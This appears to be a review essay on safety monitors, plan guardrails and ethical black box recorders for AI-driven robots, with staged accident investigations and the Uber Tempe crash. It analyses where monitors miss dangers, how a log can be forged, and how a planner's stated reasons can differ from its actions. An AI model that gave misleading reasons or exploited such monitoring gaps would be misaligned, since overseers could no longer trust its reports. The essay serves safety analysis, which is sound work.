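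In simulation, robots monitored by LabGuard had unsafe events in 23.8% of runs and a false intervention rate of 6.2% when the rules came from a type of document absent from training. With an untrained version of the model that translates rules into monitors, the figures were 39.5% and 11.3%. The fall from 39.5% to 23.8% shows the value of a better translator, because the robots were monitored in both cases. Yang and colleagues' abstract instead presents it as the effect of turning rules into monitors. Even simple text matching did fairly well, with unsafe events in 34.2% of runs and a false intervention rate of 8.3%.

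A separate test used 70 unsafe and 30 safe scripted scenarios. LabGuard caught 41 of the unsafe ones, and its precision of 85.4% implies 7 false alarms on the safe ones. To measure how many errors came from the translator, Yang and colleagues replaced its output with correct translations written by people. The checks then caught 54 unsafe scenarios and raised 4 false alarms. They missed the other 16 because LabGuard can enforce a plain-language rule only if programmers have built a matching type of check, and it has none for these dangers. One example is a reaction that gives off heat.

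Yang and colleagues also connected the monitors to a learned policy in a simulated laboratory. The safety layer changed fewer than 0.5% of the robot's control steps, and success rates rose slightly or moderately on all 14 tasks. But the safety layer itself counted the violations in these runs, so the count would omit dangers it had no check for.

Only one test, a pouring task designed to go wrong, used an independent count of violations. In that test, the full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run and raised the success rate from 10% to 40%. Most of this improvement came from a filter that sets fixed limits on the robot's position and speed and does not use the translated rules. Used alone, this filter reduced violations to 0.9 per run and raised the success rate to 30%.

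### Dangers hidden inside a single step

A planner would more likely output "take the kettle to the sideboard" than "carry the kettle past the resident". The navigation software chooses the route later, and the shortest one may pass the resident's chair. A guardrail that checks only the plan would have no basis for flagging that route.

Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *GARV*, tested this problem on RoboGuard. They used a planner called SPINE, a map with a construction area that the robot must never enter, and 14 tasks. RoboGuard's language model wrote the correct rule every time. The results were:

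- RoboGuard blocked two plans that explicitly named the construction area.
- It approved five plans with safe routes.
- It approved two plans that looked harmless but whose routes ran through the construction area.
- It gave no verdict on five plans, because SPINE and RoboGuard used different formats for inspection commands.

Engineers have to decide what the robot does when a check fails to run, as happened with the five missing verdicts. Going ahead in those cases would have left three tasks with a hazard unchecked, while stopping would have blocked two safe tasks out of seven because of a formatting error.

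GARV expands each step of a plan before checking it. It takes a map of places and connections, works out which routes the navigation software might choose, and follows each route to see whether it breaks a rule. In 28 constructed cases, this exposed all 12 hidden dangers, and the guardrail still approved all 14 safe plans. The rule check took 0.69 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.54 without the extra steps. Those times exclude building the map and expanding the plan. In separate tests on maps of 100 places, the search for unsafe routes took about 2 milliseconds or less.

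Checking every possible route can also lead to over-blocking, or stopping the robot when it would have done nothing wrong. In one of GARV's cases, two routes were equally short and only one was safe. The robot would have taken the safe one, but GARV couldn't certify the plan because the navigation software could have chosen either. If the guardrail can set the route, it can choose a safe one instead of rejecting the plan. GARV found a safe detour in 72 of 90 simulated cases, but so did a much simpler method that deleted the forbidden place from the map. GARV's search is needed only for rules that depend on earlier events, such as "enter this area only after passing the checkpoint".

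Das and colleagues prove that an approved plan breaks no rule if the map is correct and includes every route the robot might take. If a resident moves a chair, the map is no longer correct. Their tests used fixed maps and no physical robot.

### Nine tasks in ten left unfinished

In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of stricter monitoring. Their monitor, ProbGuard, is a statistical model that checks a language-model planner, GPT-4o-mini, in a simulated household. One example rule is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard estimates the risk of a violation in advance because waiting until the tenth minute would be too late.

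ProbGuard first reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts. In the stove example, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. From 30 recorded runs of each task, ProbGuard then counts how often each combination of facts follows another. Of 184 transitions from "stove off, robot in kitchen", 31 (17%) led to the stove being on. ProbGuard chains these probabilities to calculate the chance that the robot will never reach the forbidden combination, and intervenes when that chance falls below a threshold.

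Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tried two responses: stopping the robot and re-prompting the planner with a warning. The last two columns compare each setting with the unmonitored robot, assuming each run would otherwise have gone the same way.

| Response and threshold | Runs that broke a rule | Runs that finished the task | Violations prevented | Completed tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
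| Stop below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompt below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

At the strictest setting, the robot almost never broke a rule but left nine in ten tasks unfinished. If we count "violations prevented" as failures caught and "completed tasks lost" as false alarms, the best balanced accuracy among the stopping settings is about 61%, at a threshold of 0.7. At 0.9 it is 56%, not much better than stopping runs at random.

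The planner is probably part of the reason. It broke a rule in 41% of runs, so on many tasks the estimated chance of staying safe may have been below the 0.9 threshold before the robot had done anything. Stopping in those cases applies the threshold correctly but doesn't separate good runs from bad ones. A more reliable planner would probably start most tasks above the threshold, so the same setting would prevent fewer tasks from being completed.

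Re-prompting the planner gave a better compromise. The warning contains the rule, the current state and the predicted risk, so the planner can respond by turning off the stove before it leaves. But at the same threshold, re-prompting left more than five times as many violations as stopping, because the planner that made the mistake has to correct it. The care home could reasonably stop the robot when someone might be scalded and re-prompt when the risk is a stained tablecloth.

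Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated driving, where ProbGuard monitored a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation, between a hundredth of a second and almost 16 seconds in advance. At 0.7, the longest warning rose to 39 seconds, but ProbGuard also flagged every safe drive.

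Delay is less of an obstacle for ProbGuard. It takes about 430 milliseconds to calculate a risk from scratch, but it can calculate the risks for all combinations in advance and look them up in under 50 milliseconds. In driving, it took about 100 milliseconds. The estimated risk is provably close to the true one if there are enough recorded runs, but household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000, so estimates from 30 runs have no such guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues add that the proof wouldn't cover a poor choice of facts, such as one that leaves out an earlier event on which the danger depends.

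### Safe plans that still go wrong

A guardrail that checks commands only beforehand can approve "pick up the kettle" but cannot intervene if the gripper then closes on the lid instead of the handle. In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, Qin and colleagues compared such systems, including one modelled on RoboGuard, with their own continuous monitor. The systems were as good as the monitor at blocking forbidden commands, but detected none of the violations that began during execution, because they stop checking once the robot starts. The monitor detected 61.3% of these violations. When conditions changed during a task, it also reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. A care home would therefore need monitors for the robot's movements as well as a guardrail for its plans.

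Plan checks also depend on the description of the scene. If the object detector misses the dentures, the description mentions only a glass, and AESOP has nothing unusual to compare. *RoboSafe*'s microwave check can't find a fork hidden under a plate of food. LabGuard's checks need the contents, volume and temperature of every container. A simulator has those values, but a camera in a real laboratory can't show whether a liquid is acid or water.

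The half-full plate is another example of this gap. The rule "take a plate only if its owner has finished" is easy to write, and a guardrail can enforce it once the system has determined whether the owner has finished. A vision-language model may well judge this better than a novelty detector, because it can use clues such as a fork still in the resident's hand or food left on the plate. But the guardrail can be no more reliable than that judgement, and sometimes the robot can find out only by asking the resident.

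Many planners output a reason with each step, and the reason may not match the action. A planner could output "remove the empty plate" but direct the policy to a full one, and a guardrail that relied on the explanation would approve the step. RoboSafe ignores the planner's reasoning and uses only the instruction, the current observation and the proposed action. ProbGuard likewise needs only the sequence of states. Neither would catch the mistake if its data also listed the plate as empty.

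A planner and a guardrail can easily make related errors when they share a vision model. Suppose the planner proposes a wrong step in 10 plans out of 100, and the guardrail misses 10% of wrong steps. If their errors are unrelated, an average of 1 wrong step per 100 plans gets through. But if 5 of the 10 wrong steps happen because the shared vision model overlooked something, the guardrail misses all 5 and 10% of the rest, so an average of 5.5 get through.

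Using a separate model for the guardrail reduces this overlap, but models trained on similar images and text may still make similar mistakes. A different kind of evidence probably helps more. A scale in the gripper could distinguish a full plate from an empty one even if both models misjudged the image, and LabGuard's position and speed limits work regardless of what the language model has written. Engineers can measure the remaining overlap by counting how often the guardrail approves the planner's actual mistakes, instead of testing it on dangers they made up.

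## The ethical black box, as specified and as tried in staged accidents

Some mistakes will get past every detector and guardrail on a robot, and witnesses and physical evidence may not be enough to work out what happened. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that all robots should carry an ethical black box (EBB), which would continuously record the robot's sensor data and internal status, like an aircraft's flight data recorder.

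### The argument from the flight recorder

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) expect "social robots" to have more accidents per robot than factory robots. These include care robots, smart toys and self-driving cars, which work close to untrained people in untidy, changing places. Investigators have to find out what happened and why before they can recommend how to prevent a repeat. Winfield told The Guardian that establishing this would be "more or less impossible" without an internal log, according to Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an “Ethical Black Box”*.

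Anyone who deploys a social robot without a recorder accepts that its accidents may never be explained. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, call this irresponsible, and they chose the word "ethical" to make that point. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* goes further and proposes that the law require a recorder in all robots and some other AI systems.

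The history of aviation supports a weaker claim, that a missing log makes an investigation harder and less certain but not hopeless. The first national air accident agency dates from 1915, and flight recorders arrived in 1958. In the 43 years between, investigators learned a good deal from wreckage, paperwork and witnesses. Learned policies are harder to investigate without a log than old aircraft were, because a cracked wing spar is evidence of how it failed, whereas a policy that chose the wrong plate leaves nothing to examine once the plate is in the sink.

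Winfield and Jirotka also argue that robots are unlikely to win public trust without this kind of transparency. That prediction is weaker, since robot vacuum cleaners have sold in large numbers without ethical black boxes.

The comparison also leaves out who reads the recorder. When an airliner crashes, a national agency with trained staff investigates. *Robot Accident Investigation* raises the question of whom a family should call after an accident with a care robot, and in 2020 there was no established process for investigating one.

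### What the draft standard records

*A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) contains version 0.1 of an open standard, which anyone may implement free of charge. The standard covers only the data and their format, and Winfield describes it as incomplete. The recorder can be part of the robot's control software or a separate program that receives data over a network.

The log contains three types of record. A single metadata record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a person responsible for it. A single "data data" record counts the stored entries and gives the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others are robot data records, which contain what the robot sensed, decided and did. Here is a short one for the care-home robot as it takes the half-full plate, with invented values:

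| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `RD` | robot data record |
| `recS 009:00000146` | 9 fields, 146 characters |
| `ebbD 2026:10:05` | date |
| `ebbT 12:41:07:500` | time on the recorder's clock |
| `botT 12:41:07:480` | time on the robot's clock |
| `actD 014:+0012.00` | joint 14, commanded angle |
| `actV 014:+0011.40` | joint 14, actual angle |
| `tchS 02:187` | touch sensor 2, in the gripper |
| `decC 0007:owner has finished\0` | decision 7 (take the plate) and the reason |
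| `chkS 5D20C7E1` | checksum |

Other fields store the battery level, readings from motion and temperature sensors, Wi-Fi status, still images and sound clips. One field records commands to the robot, including speech that its software has transcribed, and another records the robot's replies.

Even this short record would help an investigator. The stated reason is false, because the resident had only put down her fork. The joint was within 0.6 degrees of its commanded angle, so the arm was following the software's commands, and the investigator should look at how the software classified the plate. Storing both angles also helps distinguish bad commands from outside interference. If a resident pushes the arm into a glass, the actual angle differs from the commanded one, whereas a bad command changes both together.

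Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't disturb the robot. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with their idea of also using the recorder to help a robot answer "Why did you just do that?", because the robot would have to read from it. A second copy of the log would probably avoid this conflict.

The rule is also less simple in practice than it looks. Winfield wrote an early version of the recorder for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and logged two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a decision code. As Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) describes, he expected the recorder to request these values from a server on the robot. Answering requests uses some of the robot's computing time. A strictly one-way design would have the robot send its data unprompted.

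When its storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data records first, so it always holds the most recent period of the robot's operation.

### Seven gigabytes an hour for one camera

The length of that stretch depends on how much detail the recorder stores. Suppose the care-home robot has 30 joints, counting its fingers, and logs them ten times a second. A commanded angle takes 16 characters, 4 for the label and 12 for the value, and an actual angle takes another 16. An hour of joint data is then

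30 joints × 32 characters × 10 per second × 3,600 seconds ≈ 35 million characters,

or 35 MB. Dates, times and checksums add about 8%.

Images need far more space. The draft stores them as hexadecimal text, which uses two characters for every byte, so a 100 kB image takes up 200 kB. The table shows how much history would fit on a 64 GB memory card.

| What the recorder stores | Data per hour | History on 64 GB |
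|---|---|---|
| 30 joints, ten times a second | 35 MB | 77 days |
| One camera, ten images a second | 7.2 GB | 9 hours |
| Three cameras, ten images a second | 21.6 GB | 3 hours |
| 30 joints every 2 seconds, three cameras every 10 seconds | 218 MB | 12 days |

The last row uses the draft's suggested default rates, which would suit a slow wheeled robot. The care-home robot switches to a new action chunk every half second, so three chunks out of four would have no joint record. It could also lift a plate and put it on the trolley between two images. But if the robot recorded ten images a second from all three cameras, the footage of lunch would be gone by the time a resident complained about it at supper.

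According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, an aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's event data recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds.

A robot could keep sparse records for days and also copy the last minute of full-rate data to protected storage whenever a monitor raised an alarm. A minute from three cameras takes 360 MB, so 64 GB would hold more than 170 such minutes. But most monitors would have raised no alarm over the half-full plate, so staff and residents would need a button that saves the last few minutes, and somebody would have to press it in time. Somebody also has to stop the recorder after an accident, because a robot that keeps working gradually overwrites the evidence.

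Storing images as ordinary binary files would halve the space they need, and video compression would save much more because successive images are similar. Even in the draft's format, a 2 TB drive would hold nearly four days of images from three cameras. The trade-off matters most for small, cheap robots, such as toys.

### An empty log that meets the standard

The draft standard for the EBB requires a robot data record to contain its size, the date, the time on both clocks and the checksum. Every other field is optional, so a recorder that logged only these fields every two seconds would comply. The Next Web (2022), by contrast, describes the EBB as a device built to record all the information that a robot acts on.

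The fields are presumably optional because robots differ, and a robot without a camera can't store images. It would be better to make each field compulsory for any robot that has the hardware needed to fill it.

The draft has no field for the robot's position in the room, which Winfield and colleagues wanted a recorder to store when they discussed the Pepper robot in 2020. It also has no field for force or torque, which matters when an arm touches a person. Manufacturers can put such data in fields they define themselves, but an investigator then needs the manufacturer's help to read them. Investigators also need this help with decision codes, because each manufacturer chooses what, for example, decision 7 means.

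The draft also contains simple mistakes. Its example of a robot data record omits the time on the robot's clock, which is compulsory. The checksum should come from a 64-bit function, but its eight hexadecimal characters can hold only 32 bits. Records can be a hundred characters long or 200,000, so an implementer has to decide what to do when a new record overwrites only part of an old one. None of this is hard to fix, and the paper presents the draft as a request for comments.

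The "reason" field is a bigger problem because it requires the robot's software to have a reason it can state. The e-puck follows rules written by a programmer, so when it logs that it turned left because a sensor detected an obstacle on the right, that reason is the actual cause. A VLA contains no such rules, so a separate process would have to generate any explanation. Planners' stated reasons don't always match their actions, so an investigator should treat a logged reason as another output, not as an established cause.

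*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) calls for the recorder to hold the robot's internal reasoning states, but leaves open which data to store and how often. For a large neural network, storing every internal state would take a huge amount of space, and few people could interpret the result. Storing what is needed to rerun the model is probably more useful.

### Recording enough to run the policy again

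If an investigator can run the same policy on the same inputs and get the same action, she can then change one thing at a time. She could edit the image so that the fork is back in the resident's hand, and see whether the robot still takes the plate. For this, the log would need:

- **Versions** of the policy, the planner and every monitor. Otherwise a software update between the accident and the investigation could change the result.
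- **Inputs** exactly as the models received them. These include the joint readings, the images after any shrinking or cropping, and the planner's full prompt with its standing instructions and the earlier conversation. A compressed copy of an image is a slightly different input.
- **Outputs**, meaning the planner's command and the whole action chunk, including actions that the robot skipped.
- **Random numbers**, including the noise that policies like π0 refine into each chunk.
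- **Monitor scores**, with the thresholds, alarms and fallbacks. Without these, nobody can tell a monitor that missed the problem from one whose alarm the staff ignored.

Most of this takes little space. The care-home robot computes two chunks a second. If each chunk has 20 actions of 30 four-byte numbers, the chunks take up 17 MB an hour, and the noise, which has the same dimensions, takes up another 17 MB. If the policy shrinks its images to 224 by 224 pixels, an uncompressed image takes up 150 kB, and three cameras at two images a second produce 3.3 GB an hour. That is less than half of what the draft requires for one camera at ten images a second, because this total leaves out the images the policy never used.

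The rerun may still not match exactly. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, says that a random seed is enough only if the random-number generator restarts from it under a fixed algorithm. Otherwise the log must include the generator's internal state. Storing the noise itself removes this requirement for the policy, but not for a planner that picks its words at random. Sokolov also notes that parallel processors can sum the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, so the investigator also needs the same numerical set-up.

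If she can't repeat the run exactly, she can run the policy 100 times with different noise and count how often the robot takes the plate. This may even be more useful, because a robot that takes the plate in 97 of 100 runs has a different problem from one that takes it in 3.

A planner that the care home rents from a remote provider is the weak point. The home can log the prompt and the answer, but it has no access to the model's weights or random numbers, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone investigates.

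### Showing that nobody edited the log

After an accident, the people who hold the log may have the most to lose from it. Winfield and Jirotka want the EBB to help establish accountability and responsibility. *Robot Accident Investigation* points out that aviation keeps safety investigations separate from questions of blame, so that people will speak openly. A log needs stronger protection against editing when it could do its owner more harm in court.

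The draft's checksum does not protect against tampering. A public function computes it from the record, so corrupted data will almost always produce a mismatch. But anyone who changes "owner has finished" to "owner asked for this" can compute a new checksum, and deleting a whole record leaves all the other checksums correct.

A hash chain makes editing much easier to detect. A cryptographic hash H is a short fingerprint of some data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same fingerprint. The recorder computes a hash for each record that also covers the previous hash:

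hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If somebody changes record 500, h₅₀₀ and every later hash no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from 500 onwards. To prevent this, the recorder can sign its hashes with a secret key, or send the latest hash every hour to an outsider, such as the home's insurer. A hash usually takes 32 bytes, so the hourly hashes total less than 1 kB a day, and they reveal nothing about the residents.

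A recorder that overwrites its oldest data has to keep the hash of the last record it overwrote, or the surviving chain has no starting point. Deleting records from the end leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. With hourly deposits, up to an hour of records from before the accident could disappear, although an investigator who expects a record every two seconds would notice the gap.

A signature proves which key signed the log, but not that its contents are true. Sokolov makes this point about signed, chained records of what software agents do. If an operator has secretly swapped the approved model for another, the software can still produce a validly signed log that names the approved one. He compares such a log to a logbook written by the crew, whereas people trust a flight recorder because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it.

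Sokolov's remedy is hardware attestation, which relies on a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. It works in four steps:

1. As the computer starts, it hashes each piece of software it loads and folds the hash into a register on the chip. The final value depends on everything loaded and on the order. Engineers can include the model file.
2. An independent verifier sends the computer a fresh random number.
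3. The chip signs the register values, together with the random number and a hash of the recorded outcome, using a key that it holds.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the register values with those of the approved software.

Sokolov tested four cases. An unaltered system passed, and a system with a changed model measurement failed the comparison. The verifier rejected an old signed statement because its random number was out of date, and it rejected a forged outcome because the hash didn't match. The tests used a software imitation of the chip on a single workstation, with a made-up action record and a stand-in value for the model. Sokolov describes the work as a feasibility demonstration that provides no hardware guarantee.

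The test also wasn't run on a robot, where signing every record might be too slow. Signing every record shouldn't be necessary, since signing the latest hash in the chain once a minute would cover all the records before it. Attestation wouldn't cover the sensors, so if a camera had slipped on its mount, the log would contain a correctly signed but misleading image. People would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the verifier.

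### From a log to an explanation

*Robot Accident Investigation* also sets out a procedure for using the log, based on Why-Because Analysis, a method from Peter Ladkin and colleagues. Investigators list the facts, including things that should have happened but didn't, and link them with a counterfactual test. Fact A is a cause of fact B if B would not have happened without A.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case. Rose, who lives in a retirement flat with a care robot, climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard and falls. The robot is supposed to call for help, but a neighbour finds her on the floor, and a paramedic sees the robot wandering aimlessly.

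The log shows that the robot had been losing its connection to the flat's central hub on and off for 24 hours. Its navigation sensors were producing faulty data, probably because a cleaner regularly wiped the robot with disinfectant. The log has no entry for the fall, but it shows that the robot had asked aloud several times for help with its connection, which Rose presumably hadn't understood.

The analysis treats the fall and the failure to call for help as separate accidents. The robot did not cause the fall, because Rose would have fallen without it. The failure to call for help had several causes. The robot was too far away to hear Rose, its sensors were damaged, and it received no data from the sensors in the flat. Rose had also forgotten her alarm bracelet. But the counterfactual test shows that fixing some of these problems would not have helped. The robot could not have raised the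 alarm even if it had heard her, and the bracelet also depended on the hub. The investigators therefore prioritise a backup connection through the mobile phone network.

In this case, three hours of history would not have been enough to show the pattern of lost connections. But the accident, the log and the solution were all invented, so Rose's fall illustrates the method without showing that it works.

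### Staging accidents with volunteers

RoboTIPS, a research project led by Jirotka, set out to test the recorder and the procedure with real robots and people. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) planned an experiment based on a version of Rose's story. An actor would play the resident. The neighbour and the paramedic would know nothing about robotics and would not expect an accident. Investigators from outside the project would then have one day to work out what had happened.

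The pilot, in April 2022, was less strict. Winfield recounts that five colleagues from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory played the parts, and only the man who played Rose, renamed Ross, knew the whole story. Two investigators from Oxford inspected the scene and a Pepper robot, read its log, and questioned the sometimes unreliable witnesses. They correctly worked out the robot's role. RoboTIPS (2025) reports the same result for the full version in July 2022, with five amateur actors and two expert investigators.

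The July result is weaker evidence than it sounds. *New paper* (Winfield, 2024) names Carl Macrae, an authority on accidents in aviation and healthcare, as lead investigator in all three of the project's simulations. Macrae had co-written both the 2020 plan and *Robot Accident Investigation*, which contains the full solution to Rose's case. Winfield kept the pilot's findings off his blog so that later volunteers couldn't read them there, but a version of the case had already been published. The staged fault may well have been different, since the team revised the details. Even so, the test would have been better with an investigator who had never seen the case.

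The June 2023 case concerned a girl whose attachment to her robot dog had become addictive and stressful, partly because a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. The team staged only the investigation and didn't act out harm to a child. The investigators used testimony and the log to find the cause of the misbehaviour. A virus that can change a robot's behaviour could probably also rewrite a log protected only by a public checksum.

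### The man in the exoskeleton

The project had planned to stage an accident with a driverless car, but the third case used an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) describe the case in detail in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. The device, made by Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kg. It picks up signals from the wearer's arm muscles and drives the elbows to help the wearer lift loads of up to 6 kg.

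In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to put heavy boxes on high shelves in a warehouse, while Mike scans the labels and supervises. They argue, there is a scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him on purpose, but Paul says he didn't push him at all. Mike goes home, and Paul goes back to work against his manager's advice, without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face. A supervisor finds him unconscious, and the paramedic can't move his arm because the exoskeleton has gone stiff. Paul later says it had stopped responding. The manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

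Student volunteers acted this out in Bristol on 21 February 2024. They had no lines to learn, and only the one who played Paul knew the whole plot. For safety, the organisers paused the action at the moment of the accident and helped him into position on the floor. They cut the exoskeleton's power as planned, but he wasn't moving a box at the time.

The exoskeleton sent 12 values to a laptop over Bluetooth once a second. Four were muscle readings and two were the resulting decisions to drive the left and right elbow motors. The other six were the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. An unplanned fault kept the muscle readings out of the log.

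Macrae and a second volunteer, Jack Hughes, arrived after the accident. They inspected the room and the exoskeleton, interviewed six people and then read the log. They soon realised that they had to explain two accidents.

The investigators could not determine whether Paul pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which suggested that he might not have, but without the muscle readings they had little confidence in this. Even a complete log might not have resolved the question. With one reading a second, a half-second shove would fall between readings about half the time. The exoskeleton measured only the elbows, and people can push with their shoulders. Mike's complaint was also about Paul's intent, which none of the logged sensors could measure.

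They were much more confident about the falling box. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. This supported Paul's account over his manager's. The paramedic's evidence about the stiff arm already pointed to the machine, so the log mainly added a probable cause and a time.

Winfield and colleagues are inconsistent about how strong this evidence is. They call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of power loss, but later recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular record that the robot is switched on and working, because zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The second view is right. A motor's temperature doesn't fall to zero in a second, so the zeros were missing readings, which a broken Bluetooth link might also have produced. A broken link would also have interrupted a heartbeat sent over it. A small recorder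 on the exoskeleton, with its own battery, could distinguish power loss from a broken link.

The investigators also concluded that the power failed while Paul was lifting. The organisers had cut the power at a different moment, so the log can't have shown a loaded arm, and that conclusion must have come from testimony.

They made four recommendations. Co-workers should keep a minimum distance from anyone in an exoskeleton, and a manager's instruction to stop work should be binding. The exoskeleton should not freeze under load when it loses power, and an alarm should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail. The alarm recommendation may come from a misunderstanding, because the paper mentions only a fault that kept the muscle readings out of the log and describes the exoskeleton as otherwise working normally.

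Macrae and Hughes found the log hard to interpret, and neither was an expert on exoskeletons. They asked for software that could plot the values over time or replay the movements. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews, because it would have helped them ask better questions. But they saw a risk in reading it first, since a log can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened.

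### What the role-play can't measure

Staged accidents are good at finding practical faults. The missing muscle readings, the ambiguous zeros and the need for a replay tool all came up in one day, but might have gone unnoticed for years if the specification had stayed on paper. Staged accidents also include human witnesses with imperfect memories, which tests with crash-test dummies or computer simulations can't provide.

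The staged accidents don't show how much the recorder helped. Winfield and colleagues conclude that the EBB had a critical role, but no second team investigated the same accident without the log. The investigators might have reached the same conclusions from the witnesses and an inspection of the power supply. The people who judged the answers had also written the stories and designed the recorder. One of the paper's co-authors played the manufacturer's representative and had every reason to cooperate, whereas a real company facing a lawsuit might not.

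Winfield and colleagues accept that their enactments aren't strictly repeatable, but reply that the same is true of any experiment with real robots and people. That is fair, but such experiments can still have a comparison group. The 2020 plan would have made this fairly easy, because its investigators were to receive written witness statements. The organisers could stage an accident once, give every team the same statements and photographs, and give the log to only half the teams. Since the organisers know what happened, they could score each team's answers.

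If 80% of teams found the cause with the log and 40% without it, an experiment would need about 23 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Some of the investigators could be students, although they might depend on the log more than Macrae would. A third group could receive a log with one false entry, to measure how often a persuasive record leads people to the wrong answer.

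## What incidents and fleets in service have shown

The organisers of a staged accident know what happened, so they can check the investigators' conclusions. After a real accident, the log may be the only detailed record, and the company holding it may be reluctant to share it. Self-driving cars provide the best-documented cases, because they carry many sensors, log most of what their software does, and attract official attention when they hurt somebody.

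### One second without braking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat, but software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's log:

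| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | stationary |
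| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman from about 107 metres away, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which it needed to work out a direction of travel. It also treated unknown objects as stationary. A woman walking steadily across the road therefore appeared in the data as a series of new objects, many of them stationary. Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a marked crossing.

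Uber's software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the software was allowed to use. This triggered a feature Uber called action suppression, which held back emergency braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard again and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

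If a collision was still avoidable after the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact and the operator grabbed the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have had a limited effect, because Uber capped the braking at 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly it could build up. A rough calculation from the logged speeds, ignoring the brakes' response time, suggests that braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to between 31 and 35 mph. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to 22 or 23 mph.

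An earlier alarm could have prevented the crash. The classification had changed several times by 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's original limits. A monitor that flagged unstable classifications, much as STAC flags unstable action chunks, might therefore have raised an alarm in time. Its false-alarm rate is unknown and could be high if classifications of distant objects often change. The car's own fault monitoring reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

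Uber had also switched off a second monitor, the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritise commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

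Waiting to see whether an alarm persists is a common way to reduce false alarms, and the running averages in laboratory monitors have a similar effect. Waiting is riskier when the robot is moving fast. Uber's car travelled 19 metres during its one-second wait. The NTSB accepted that a brief wait may be technically reasonable in an experimental system, but criticised Uber for combining it with a rule against braking when braking could only make a crash less severe.

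After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it, and reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Uber didn't say how many miles the cars drove or how often they braked, and the cars were now testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Uber had also improved the software that classified and tracked pedestrians.

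### Several recorders in one car

The car slowed from 44.8 mph to 39 mph in the last few seconds. The log shows that the software had planned most of this slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact, for a right turn at the next junction. From speed data alone, investigators could not have told whether the car was slowing for the turn or making a late attempt to avoid the woman.

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction. Records from a video service showed that her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. A camera facing her showed that, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards where she had put the phone.

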